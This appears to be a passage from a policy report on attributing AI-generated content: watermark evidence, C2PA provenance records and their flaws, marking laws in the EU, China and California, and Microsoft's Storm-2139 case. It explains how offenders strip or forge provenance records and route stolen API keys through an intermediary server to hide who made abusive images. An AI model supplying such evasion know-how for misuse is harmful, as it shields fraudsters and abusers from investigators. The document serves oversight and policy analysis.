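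When American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Text watermarks do poorly on the second point. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it sets its detector's threshold or how often the detector makes mistakes in real use. Checking a false-positive rate of one in 90,000 would take hundreds of thousands of texts that are known to be unmarked and resemble the text in the case.

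The accused has no independent way to dispute a watermark match. The company that made the mark holds the key, runs the detector and decides what counts as a match. The defence could ask the court to give its own expert access, but the company would have good reason to resist, because anyone with the key could learn to remove or forge the mark. Nemecek and colleagues want accredited auditors, published error rates and a way to challenge a result without relying on the company alone. They also mention designs that let anyone check a mark with a public key but not forge one.

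Even a correct match may prove little about the offence. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg observes that Claude's watermark shows that Claude processed a text, not that Claude wrote it from scratch. The sender of a threat could have composed it and used Claude only to translate it. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* makes a similar point about students and office workers, whose use of AI may or may not deserve criticism. The important questions under a conduct rule are who sent the message and what they intended. In the New Hampshire case, investigators answered both from phone records, e-mails and interviews.

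### Who may look for the marks

Watermarks can expose lawful users as well as offenders, even if the marks identify only the tool. Huang and colleagues describe a scammer who scans a person's public posts to learn which topics they need AI help with, then uses this to target them. A compliance team that receives a detector to check published reports might also use it on employees' private drafts. If the marks also identified users, whoever held the keys could connect an anonymous post to a customer account. That would help to find a blackmailer or, just as easily, a whistleblower who had used a chatbot to improve their English.

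Huang and colleagues propose detection keys that work only on certain kinds of content, and they have built a working prototype. At a conference, for example, each senior reviewer could get a key that finds marks only in papers on their own subject. All other marked papers would look unmarked to anyone with that key. The scheme wouldn't stop a reviewer from misusing the key within their own subject, and the AI company would still hold a master key.

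Guan and colleagues limit access in another way. Their system reads the identifier only after a separate program has flagged the image and its caption as harmful. This protects most users as long as the program is accurate and the operator follows the procedure. But every image contains the identifier, so a government or a new owner of the company could later change the rules and apply them to images that people had already shared.

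## Signed provenance records: the C2PA standard

A signed provenance record is a block of metadata attached to an image, video, sound file or document, with a digital signature to reveal tampering. It can hold far more information than a watermark, and anyone with the right software can read it, but it is much easier to remove. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon joined in 2024, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

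### How software makes a record

A camera, editing program or AI generator makes the record when it produces a file. It first writes assertions, or statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and requires two of them in every record. One lists the actions the software performed, such as "created" or "edited". The other contains a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Changing the picture changes the hash, so a validator (a program that checks records) will detect a record copied from one picture to another.

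The software then combines the assertions into a claim, signs it with a private key, and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the list in mid-2026. The software can also request a signed time-stamp from an outside service to show that the record existed by a certain date.

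A validator recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If all three checks pass, the viewer knows that an accepted signer made these statements and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the hash covers. C2PA points out that the statements may still be false.

The hash may not cover the whole file, because the standard lets software exclude some metadata from it so that a photographer can later delete a location without invalidating the record. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without any warning.

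The signature normally belongs to the company that made the tool. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an optional addition that lets a person or organisation attach their own name to a file. Someone planning to break the law would have no reason to use it.

### One image from generator to platform

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for a picture of a polling station on fire, edits it in Photoshop and posts it on election day to keep people from voting.

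OpenAI signs the original picture. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) found that the record of a video from OpenAI's Sora included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Anyone with the original file can therefore verify which company's tool made the picture, but not who typed the request. The police would have to ask OpenAI which account made the request, as they would after finding a watermark.

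Photoshop keeps OpenAI's record and adds its own. C2PA calls the earlier version of the picture an "ingredient". Photoshop checks the ingredient's record, notes the result, lists its own edits, calculates a new hash and signs the new record with a certificate that leads back to Adobe. A viewer can trace the picture back through Photoshop to ChatGPT. If the man had taken a screenshot of the picture and edited that, the history would have started with the screenshot.

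The platform then compresses the picture again and usually discards both records. Other users see at most a label, and they have to trust that the platform got it right. The platform can still identify the account that posted the picture. In this case, that helps the police more than anything in the records, because the offence is deceiving voters, not making the picture.

### Tests of what platforms keep and display

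The Washington Post uploaded its Sora video to eight social platforms in October 2025. Although the test used only one video, all eight platforms removed its provenance record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

The online publication Indicator has run larger tests. In autumn 2025 it put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. For a March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what the reporter posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

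Labelling worked well when the generator and the platform used the same method. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's tools. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that Meta's image-generation website did not seem to add C2PA records. Meta marks these images in a different metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

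These results probably overstate how many deliberate fakes the platforms would label, because the testers did not report trying to remove the records before uploading. A person who wanted to deceive people could remove them by taking a screenshot.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA records but sometimes use them only internally. A platform that saved what it read could still tell the police which tool made a picture after deleting the record from the public copy. Outsiders can't tell how many platforms save this information.

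### Recovering a record after a platform removes it

The C2PA standard includes a way to recover a lost record. The company that signs a picture can store a copy of the record in a searchable database and hide a watermark containing the record's reference number in the picture. If a platform removes the record, a validator can read the watermark, look up the number and retrieve the copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds less information than a record but may survive long enough for a validator to find the record with it.

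The database can also use a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's appearance. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes the picture. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the picture, so an offender has no mark to remove.

However, similar pictures can have similar fingerprints, so if a forger slightly alters a genuine news photo, a search could return the genuine photo's record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore describes an extra step in which the validator compares the file's hash with the one in the stored record. The forged photo would fail this test, but so would a genuine photo that a platform had compressed. A person would have to compare the two pictures to tell whether the photo had been forged or only compressed.

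Recovery helps most with offenders who used a commercial generator and didn't try to hide it. It can't help if the signer stored no copy, or if the offender ran an open-weight model that never made a record.

### How C2PA differs from signed phone calls

C2PA uses the same kind of cryptography as STIR/SHAKEN, the system for signing phone calls, but a C2PA signer describes a file and the tool that made it, whereas a phone company can vouch for its customer. C2PA's two "assurance levels" measure how well a product is protected against misuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Even a product at the higher level may have no information about the person using it.

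| | Signed calls (STIR/SHAKEN) | Signed files (C2PA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches | Phone company | Usually the maker of the camera, editor or AI tool |
| For what | The customer and their right to the number, at level A | How the tool made or changed the file |
| Who controls entry | The FCC, through the Robocall Mitigation Database | C2PA and the certificate authorities it accepts |
| Who can expel a signer | The FCC | C2PA controls the lists; certificates can also be revoked |
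| Effect of expulsion | Other phone companies must refuse its calls | Validators may report a problem, but platforms can still accept its files |
| How to trace backwards | Each phone company must answer within 24 hours | Read the history in the file, if it survives |

The chain of ingredients is C2PA's closest equivalent to a traceback. It is faster than a traceback because a viewer can read the whole chain without asking any company. But it shows how the file changed, not how it passed between people. If one person makes a picture, a second edits it and a third posts it, the chain may identify the tools the first two used but none of the people. The C2PA standard does not require a toolmaker to look up the user when an investigator asks.

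C2PA's lists of trusted authorities and approved products look more like the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. According to C2PA, a company must sign a legal agreement and submit evidence about its product's security to join the list of products. Only then can it get a certificate from an authority on the trust list. When the programme began, companies vouched for their own compliance, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). The FCC's database has a similar weakness.

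But C2PA can't order platforms to refuse a signer's files, the way the FCC can order phone companies to refuse another company's calls. If C2PA removed an AI generator from its list, people could still post the generator's pictures on any platform that accepts unsigned files, as almost all now do.

### Nikon's false signatures

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, it confirmed a serious flaw. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture the camera had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

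Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service. In September, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the camera. Honest photographers lost their proof too, much as a phone company's lawful customers lose service when the FCC expels the company.

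Even then, validators continued to accept the pug picture. They could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but by default they didn't. When Horshack forced them to check, his pictures correctly failed. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. They found that one of Adobe's validators still reported a valid signature more than six months later. Another validator reported the same picture as invalid, but didn't show that the certificate had been revoked.

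C2PA made these checks optional to protect privacy, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download a list of all revoked certificates instead, which would reveal less, but C2PA's standard forbids this. C2PA recommends that the signing software record the certificate's status when it signs. This record would probably not have exposed the pug image, because Nikon had not yet revoked the certificate when the camera signed it.

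C2PA has since tightened the rules on who can sign. On 1 January 2026 it froze its early, temporary trust list, so new signers have to go through the conformance programme. The official trust list makes it harder to pass off a home-made certificate as genuine. When Goedecke tested a forged picture that Golaszewski's co-researcher Neal Krawetz had made before the official list existed, a validator flagged the signer as untrusted.

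The list doesn't help when an approved product signs something false. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme's first version approved products without examining their code or how they worked. They say that version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. In August, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) showed that a phone camera app with the highest assurance level could also sign an AI image as a real photo.

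Genuine records can also fail validation. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates. American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, so a record like this could become useless as evidence before that period ends.

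### What a missing record proves

At present, a missing record proves almost nothing. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reported that 15 of 6,845 images collected from the web (0.22%) had a record. According to Goedecke, about 600 of the 900,000 images that the forensic website FotoForensics processes each year have one, and nearly all of those 600 are AI-generated. An image without a record could be an ordinary photo, an AI image that has lost its record, or the output of a tool that never adds one.

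C2PA is therefore more useful to honest publishers than to investigators. A newspaper can sign its photos so that readers can recognise a fake that uses its name. The IPTC keeps a separate list of verified news publishers, and each publisher's certificates may sign only for that publisher. The British government began a trial on some of its own material in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. These records identify a responsible organisation only because it wants to be identified.

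Goedecke thinks that C2PA could become much more useful if every camera and phone signed its pictures and every platform kept the records. An unsigned picture would then be rare and suspicious. A simple example shows how close to universal signing would have to be. Suppose people post a million pictures that they present as real photos, and 10,000 of them are fakes without a record. If 90% of the 990,000 genuine photos have a record, the other 99,000 don't, and the chance that an unsigned picture is fake is

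10,000 / (10,000 + 99,000) ≈ 9%.

If 99% of the genuine photos have a record, only 9,900 don't, and the chance that an unsigned picture is fake rises to about 50%. Someone who treated every unsigned picture as fake would still be wrong about half the time. If platforms then removed a third of those records, the chance would fall to about 3%.

Goedecke expects reaching this point to take many years and probably new laws. In mid-2026, he wrote that Google's Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photos by default. Apple may be building its own system. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* found signs of one in a test version of the iPhone's software, but the system did not appear to use C2PA.

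Signed phone calls are a good test of this argument. Years after the FCC's signing deadline, some lawful calls that have crossed older networks are still unsigned, so a phone company that blocked every unsigned call would block them too. Most of the suspect calls traced in 2025 were signed. If unsigned pictures became suspicious, forgers would have a similar reason to get their fakes signed, as Horshack did with the pug.

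A signature on a bad call at least leads to a phone company that the FCC can expel, but one on a fake photo might lead only to a camera maker that sold the camera years ago and doesn't know who owns it now. Pictures also last longer than calls, so even if every new camera started signing its photos tomorrow, existing unsigned photos would still circulate.

Making unsigned pictures suspicious would also harm some honest people. Masnick, writing for Techdirt in August 2026, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously send journalists evidence of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software adds C2PA records and has her name and e-mail address. Goedecke expects whistleblowers to remove such records, as many already do with other metadata. But if people distrusted unsigned footage, the filmmaker would have to choose between protecting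 her identity and being believed.

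## Laws that require AI content to be marked: the European Union, China and California

Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves whether to mark their output, and few did. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies only three that had deployed hidden watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. China made marking compulsory that month, and the European Union and California followed on 2 August 2026. A mark that complies with any of these laws should help an investigator identify the company whose tool made a file, but only China also requires that company to know who its users are.

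### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers marking. It gives one duty to providers, who offer AI systems under their own name, and another to deployers, who use them.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the images, video, sound and text that their systems generate, and they must give people a way to detect it. Systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in are exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also exclude very short text, such as image captions, and computer code, so an AI-written virus needs no mark.

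Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A less intrusive notice is enough for obvious satire, fiction and art.

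If Steve Kramer had made his fake Biden calls to voters in the EU after these rules took effect, he would probably have counted as a deployer, even though he paid a magician to make the recording. Under the guidelines, a company remains the deployer when freelancers run the AI system on its behalf and under its control, and the same reasoning should apply to a self-employed consultant like him. Kramer would have had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, which someone trying to deceive voters would not do. The rule would have let the authorities punish him for one more violation once they had found him, but it would not have helped them find him.

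Private individuals have no labelling duty when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission gives the example of people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Other laws, such as those on fraud or elections, still apply to them. Social media platforms aren't deployers either if they only carry what others have made. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks, but a platform that deletes a provenance record doesn't violate Article 50.

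The guidelines come closest to attribution in their treatment of AI agents. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, for example, it should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. But a fraudster can have the agent give a false name, as was also possible under the 1991 American rule on recorded calls. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

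### Dates, fines and enforcement in the EU

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks, but deployers got no extension.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. On 2 December, a separate ban took effect on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The fine for violating it is up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

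National authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone can complain to them. The EU's AI Office supervises providers that build systems on their own general-purpose models, which should include OpenAI and Anthropic. There has been little time for enforcement. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October. A Chinese news report, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026), describes it as the EU's first fully set up national AI enforcement body. The office can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system. The common technical standards for marks and detectors are still unfinished.

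### The code of practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail how companies can comply with Article 50. Signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 and show by other means that it does, and it can expect more questions from the authorities.

The code requires two marks on images, video, sound and documents such as PDFs. One is digitally signed metadata stating that AI generated or altered the content, which a C2PA record could provide. The other is a hidden watermark, which may survive when a platform deletes the metadata. Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark, because the drafters thought current methods needed about that much text to work with even basic reliability. Nemecek and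 colleagues got poor results with SynthID-Text at that length, which suggests that the drafters were optimistic.

The code only encourages companies to put their name in the metadata. An investigator can often identify the company anyway, because a digital signature shows who signed the file and only the right detector can read a watermark. But the company behind the mark may not be the one that served the offender. The code allows an app's developer to rely on marks added by the company that supplied its AI model, or to use another firm's marking technology. Google says it is working on its SynthID watermark with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). If a mark leads only to the supplier of a model, the police must ask the supplier which app made the file, then ask the app's developer which customer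 requested it. The traceback of the Biden calls also stopped one company short of the one that served the offender.

A company could make this search much easier by logging, which means keeping a copy of everything its system produces, or by storing fingerprints of its pictures and recordings. The code makes both optional, and neither can replace the two layers of marking. A company that keeps logs must limit them to the output, let users control what it stores and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues state that these provisions create no general commitment to keep users' prompts or monitor users. A company can therefore follow the code fully and have no record of who made a picture.

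Every signatory must offer a free detector. If the public may see the content, they must be able to use the detector, but a company may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts. This exception fits Anthropic's decision to offer its detector only to selected organisations. Police, regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups always get free access. They can also download a signed copy of the result with the time of the test and a hash of the file, which would help show a court what somebody tested. The company must delete the uploaded file immediately afterwards.

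Someone who finds a suspicious picture without metadata may have to try one detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can build a shared detector, agree on a way to pass queries between detectors, or add a public "signpost" to each file that shows which detector to use. They must also measure how often their detectors make mistakes, including on content that has been compressed, translated or deliberately attacked, but the code sets no maximum error rate.

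According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden voice, are not on the list. Companies that are not on the list may still mark their output. ElevenLabs, for example, is one of Google's partners on SynthID.

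### China's labels and content numbers

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content*, which the country's internet regulator issued with three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI content, such as a notice on an image or a spoken announcement in a recording. They also require hidden metadata that includes the AI provider's name or code and a number for the item. They encourage watermarks but don't require them.

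Platforms must check the metadata of what people upload. If it identifies a file as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If the user declares nothing but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI content. In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and another number to the metadata. This system is the closest of the three to a traceback, because a file with intact metadata can show which company generated it and which platform spread it.

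The numbers in the metadata are useful to the police because earlier rules, in force since January 2023, require Chinese companies that offer tools for generating or altering media to verify each user's identity and keep logs. Companies can verify users through a mobile phone number or national identity number, for example. An investigator can take the number in the metadata to the AI company and ask which verified account it belongs to. The platform, which must also verify the identity of people who post, can identify the account that uploaded the file.

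A user with a legitimate reason can ask for a file without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the file. This serves lawful uses better than a ban on unlabelled files, because a film studio can get an unlabelled image and the authorities can still find out who received it.

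The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. People can still avoid the metadata by taking screenshots or using open-weight models, and a verified account may belong to a "straw principal" who sold or lent it.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A 2025 amendment postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). TechInformed reports that the Act is now in effect.

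The Act applies to providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California. It covers images, video and sound but, unlike the EU and Chinese rules, not text, according to the National Law Review. The provider must put a hidden disclosure in each file that gives the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also let users add a visible label.

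The provider's free detection tool must show what these disclosures contain about the AI system, but must not reveal personal information about the user. A journalist could use the tool to learn which company's system made a picture and when. The police would still have to ask the company who requested the picture, and the Act doesn't require the company to know.

The amendment brought in other gatekeepers, with later deadlines:

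| Date | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Large AI providers | Mark files and offer a free detector |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Find provenance data, show it to users and preserve it |
| 1 January 2027 | Websites that host AI systems for download | Stop offering systems that don't add the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Build in provenance marks for new devices |

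The platform rule covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. According to the California Legislature, they must check for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, a description that fits C2PA. According to CalMatters' *AB 853*, they must also show whether AI made or altered the content, which system or device produced it, and whether it has a digital signature. All eight platforms that The Washington Post tested in 2025 removed the provenance record from its fake video. From January, large platforms that remove these records in California may be breaking the law.

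The rule on hosting sites could cover some open-weight models, which are otherwise hard to control through the marking laws. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* describes the rule as a ban on distributing systems that don't comply. An American website that distributes a foreign developer's model can't ignore California as easily as the developer can. The FCC uses phone companies in the same way when it orders them to refuse a foreign company's calls.

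The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a platform committed one continuous violation for a whole year, it would owe

365 × $5,000 = $1,825,000.

For the largest platforms this is a minor expense. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty.

The federal government may try to stop the Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information. An executive order can't suspend a state law by itself, so California can enforce the Act unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The free-speech objection has also come up at the state level. Fábrega and colleagues note that Louisiana's governor vetoed a bill on AI content partly over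 First Amendment concerns.

### One harmful picture under three laws

Suppose the police find the AI-generated picture of a burning polling station, posted on election day to keep people from voting, with its marks intact.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mark shows | That AI made it, and usually which company marked it | AI provider, item number and, once posted, the platform | AI provider, system, time and unique identifier |
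| Who can read it | The public, but text watermarks may be limited to experts | Anyone can see the label; software can read the metadata | The public, through a free tool |
| Must the AI provider verify users? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can be punished under the marking rules | Providers and professional deployers | Providers, platforms and users | Providers, platforms, hosting sites and device makers |

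The level of detail in the mark affects how easily a company can search its records. Suppose a service generates 10 million pictures a day at a steady rate and has kept logs. A time accurate to the second would narrow the search to about

10,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 116 pictures.

An investigator could look through these by eye, but a unique number would identify one directly. The EU code requires a time-stamp in the metadata where the system has the time available, but not a unique number. Neither will identify the user if the service has kept no logs.

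The man who posted the picture should have declared it AI-made under China's rules, but he might not have broken the marking rules in the EU or California. The EU doesn't require a label from someone acting in a purely personal capacity, and California's Act regulates companies and doesn't punish the person who posts. In all three places, punishing him for deceiving voters would depend on other laws. Only the Chinese rules ensure that an identity is on file.

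All three have rules that formally apply to foreign companies. The EU's rules cover a foreign provider that sells its system there or whose output people use there, although the European Commission makes an exception for uses that the provider could not have foreseen or did not authorise. They also cover a foreign deployer that expects its deepfake to circulate in the EU, for example because it posted the deepfake on the open internet. California's law applies to a foreign company if people in the state can use its system. The EU and California can't easily collect a fine from a company with no assets within their reach. China relies less on fines, because its 2023 rules on generative AI let the internet regulator have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

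### What 43 bills and laws meant by "watermarking"

Fábrega and colleagues examined whether American and European legislators understood the technology they were regulating. They searched legislative trackers and official websites for documents published between 1 January 2022 and 3 January 2025. They found 43 legislative documents, of which 32 came from American states, ten came from Congress and one was the EU's AI Act. Only seven had become law. They also included six other official documents, such as guidance from government agencies. Two researchers sorted the contents of all 49 into 13 themes, and their classifications agreed closely.

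The clearest mismatch was over the word "watermark," which engineers use for a pattern within the content. In the documents, "watermarking" sometimes meant a hidden pattern, sometimes also a visible logo or metadata, and sometimes any method of tracing where content came from. The difference affects enforcement because these methods fail in different ways. If a law required only a "watermark," and the term was meant to include metadata, a company could comply with a mark that disappears in a screenshot.

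The documents also differed in what they covered. Six bills didn't define artificial intelligence. Some applied to all synthetic content, while others covered only deceptive depictions of people. Many were vague about how much AI had to contribute, so it could be unclear whether a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post had to disclose it.

The study ends in January 2025, so it doesn't cover California's amendment or the EU code. It also leaves out China because it covers only the United States and the EU. The newer rules fix some of these problems. Bontcheva and colleagues define watermarks, metadata, fingerprints and logs separately, and they explain why one method isn't enough. The study is therefore better evidence of what legislators were proposing in 2023 and 2024 than of the rules now in force.

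### Do marking laws bind only the honest?

One objection to all these laws is that the worst offenders will remove the marks or use an open-weight model that adds none. The EU rules require an open-source AI system to mark its output, but according to the guidelines, a developer that releases only the underlying model has no such duty. Somebody else can then build the model into a system and ignore the marking requirement.

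The best argument for laws that require marking is that they change what ordinary companies do. Fábrega and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to mark their output voluntarily, since customers may dislike it. OpenAI developed a text watermark but chose not to use it, citing false matches, unfairness to people writing in a second language and the ease of removing the mark. The researchers cite a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its text. A legal duty reduces this commercial risk because a company's main competitors have to mark their output too. Such a duty led Anthropic to watermark Claude's text.

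If most popular tools mark their output, an offender has to know about the marks and take the trouble to remove them. Careless offenders like Kramer, or the reviewers whom the ICML conference caught, may not do so.

Widespread compliance would also make it easier to act against the companies that don't comply. The marking laws include only parts of a system like the one the FCC uses to expel phone companies. China can block a service, a national authority in the EU, such as Poland's, can order a company to stop using one, and California will soon be able to penalise websites that distribute AI systems that don't mark their output. None of these powers allows authorities to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

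## Customer records at AI companies: the Storm-2139 case

Investigators can trace a watermark or provenance record to a person only with the customer records of the company whose tool made the file. AI companies keep some of these records even where no marking law requires it, because they have to bill customers and catch abuse. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for selling stolen access to its AI image service. The case shows how much these records contain and how they can identify the wrong party, since the accounts belonged to companies the group had stolen from.

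### What the records contain

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), anyone who opens an account on Azure, its cloud platform, must give an accurate name, location and contact details. Most Azure services also require payment. Requests to OpenAI's models through Azure usually include an access key, a string of 52 random characters that identifies the customer. Microsoft says it stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and files them by customer. Like any internet service, it can also see the network address that a request comes from.

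With records like these, a company could trace an output that has no watermark. If somebody received a threatening letter written with a model on Azure, Microsoft could in principle search its stored outputs for an unusual sentence from the letter and find the account used to generate it. One such sentence might be enough, whereas detecting a text watermark takes several hundred tokens. But the police would first have to guess which company to ask, and the search would fail if the sender had reworded the letter.

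It would also fail if the sender waited six weeks before posting the letter, because Microsoft would have deleted the record by then. Microsoft also lets approved customers with confidential data switch off abuse monitoring, in which case it stores none of their prompts or outputs. Its reviewers are normally allowed to read stored material only after the monitoring system has flagged it, so they might never see a politely worded scam letter.

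Even a successful search may identify only the developer of an app built on Azure, and the police would then need that developer's records. Microsoft's contract makes customers responsible for how their users behave, but it doesn't give Microsoft the users' names. Lingo similarly relied on Life Corporation's promise to check its own customers.

### Other people's keys

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, the head of Microsoft's team for detecting AI incidents, learned that somebody was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft says the customers had left their keys exposed on a public platform. Several of the customers were American companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

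Microsoft alleges that some members of the group wrote software for using the stolen keys, others adapted it and sold access, and their customers made the images. The software sent each request through an intermediary server, which attached a stolen key and passed the request to Microsoft. Microsoft's records would therefore have shown an honest customer's account and the intermediary's connection, not the person who typed the request. An investigator who relied on the account records alone would have traced the requests to a Pennsylvania company that was itself a victim. The same thing happens when robocallers hack a business's phone system.

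The group's own server held more useful evidence. It logged prompts and saved the finished images to a rented computer in Virginia. Those images still had the C2PA provenance records that Microsoft's service had attached, although the group's software could strip the records and substitute its own metadata. Microsoft says the records helped its investigators trace many of the images to their source, which mattered for a lawsuit over misuse of its service.

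### How Microsoft put names to the aliases

Microsoft first sued ten unnamed people. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*, the company knew them at that point only by the websites and tools they used, and believed that at least three lived outside the United States. The court still let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft also expected the site to provide evidence about who ran the operation and how they made money from it.

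The court papers became public on Friday 10 January 2025, and the group started to fall apart the next day. A user of the message board 4chan discussed the real name of a member known as "Fiz", Jessica Lyons reported for The Register. Somebody also e-mailed one of Microsoft's lawyers that day to say that the person they wanted was "drago". "They started giving up information on each other," said Maurice Mason, a Microsoft investigator. Other people posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online.

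Microsoft named four people on 27 February: Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") in Iran, Alan Krysiak ("Drago") in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, but kept the right to refile them.

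These are allegations, and tips from people under suspicion are weak evidence for them because the senders had a motive to blame somebody else. One sender complained to Microsoft that the "old guys" it was suing didn't sell anything and that a rival group did. Microsoft presumably checked the names against other evidence, but it has said little about how. In Yadegarnia's case, the complaint mentions only "investigation and discovery", which can include using a court's power to demand records from other companies.

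The users were harder to identify than the sellers. The amended complaint covers seven users but names none of them. Microsoft knew four only by their aliases and placed the other three in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Those three had used stolen access but did not appear to have made any prohibited images. An anonymous tipster claimed that a single intermediary server had more than 3,500 users. If that is right, Microsoft sued at most about one user in 500.

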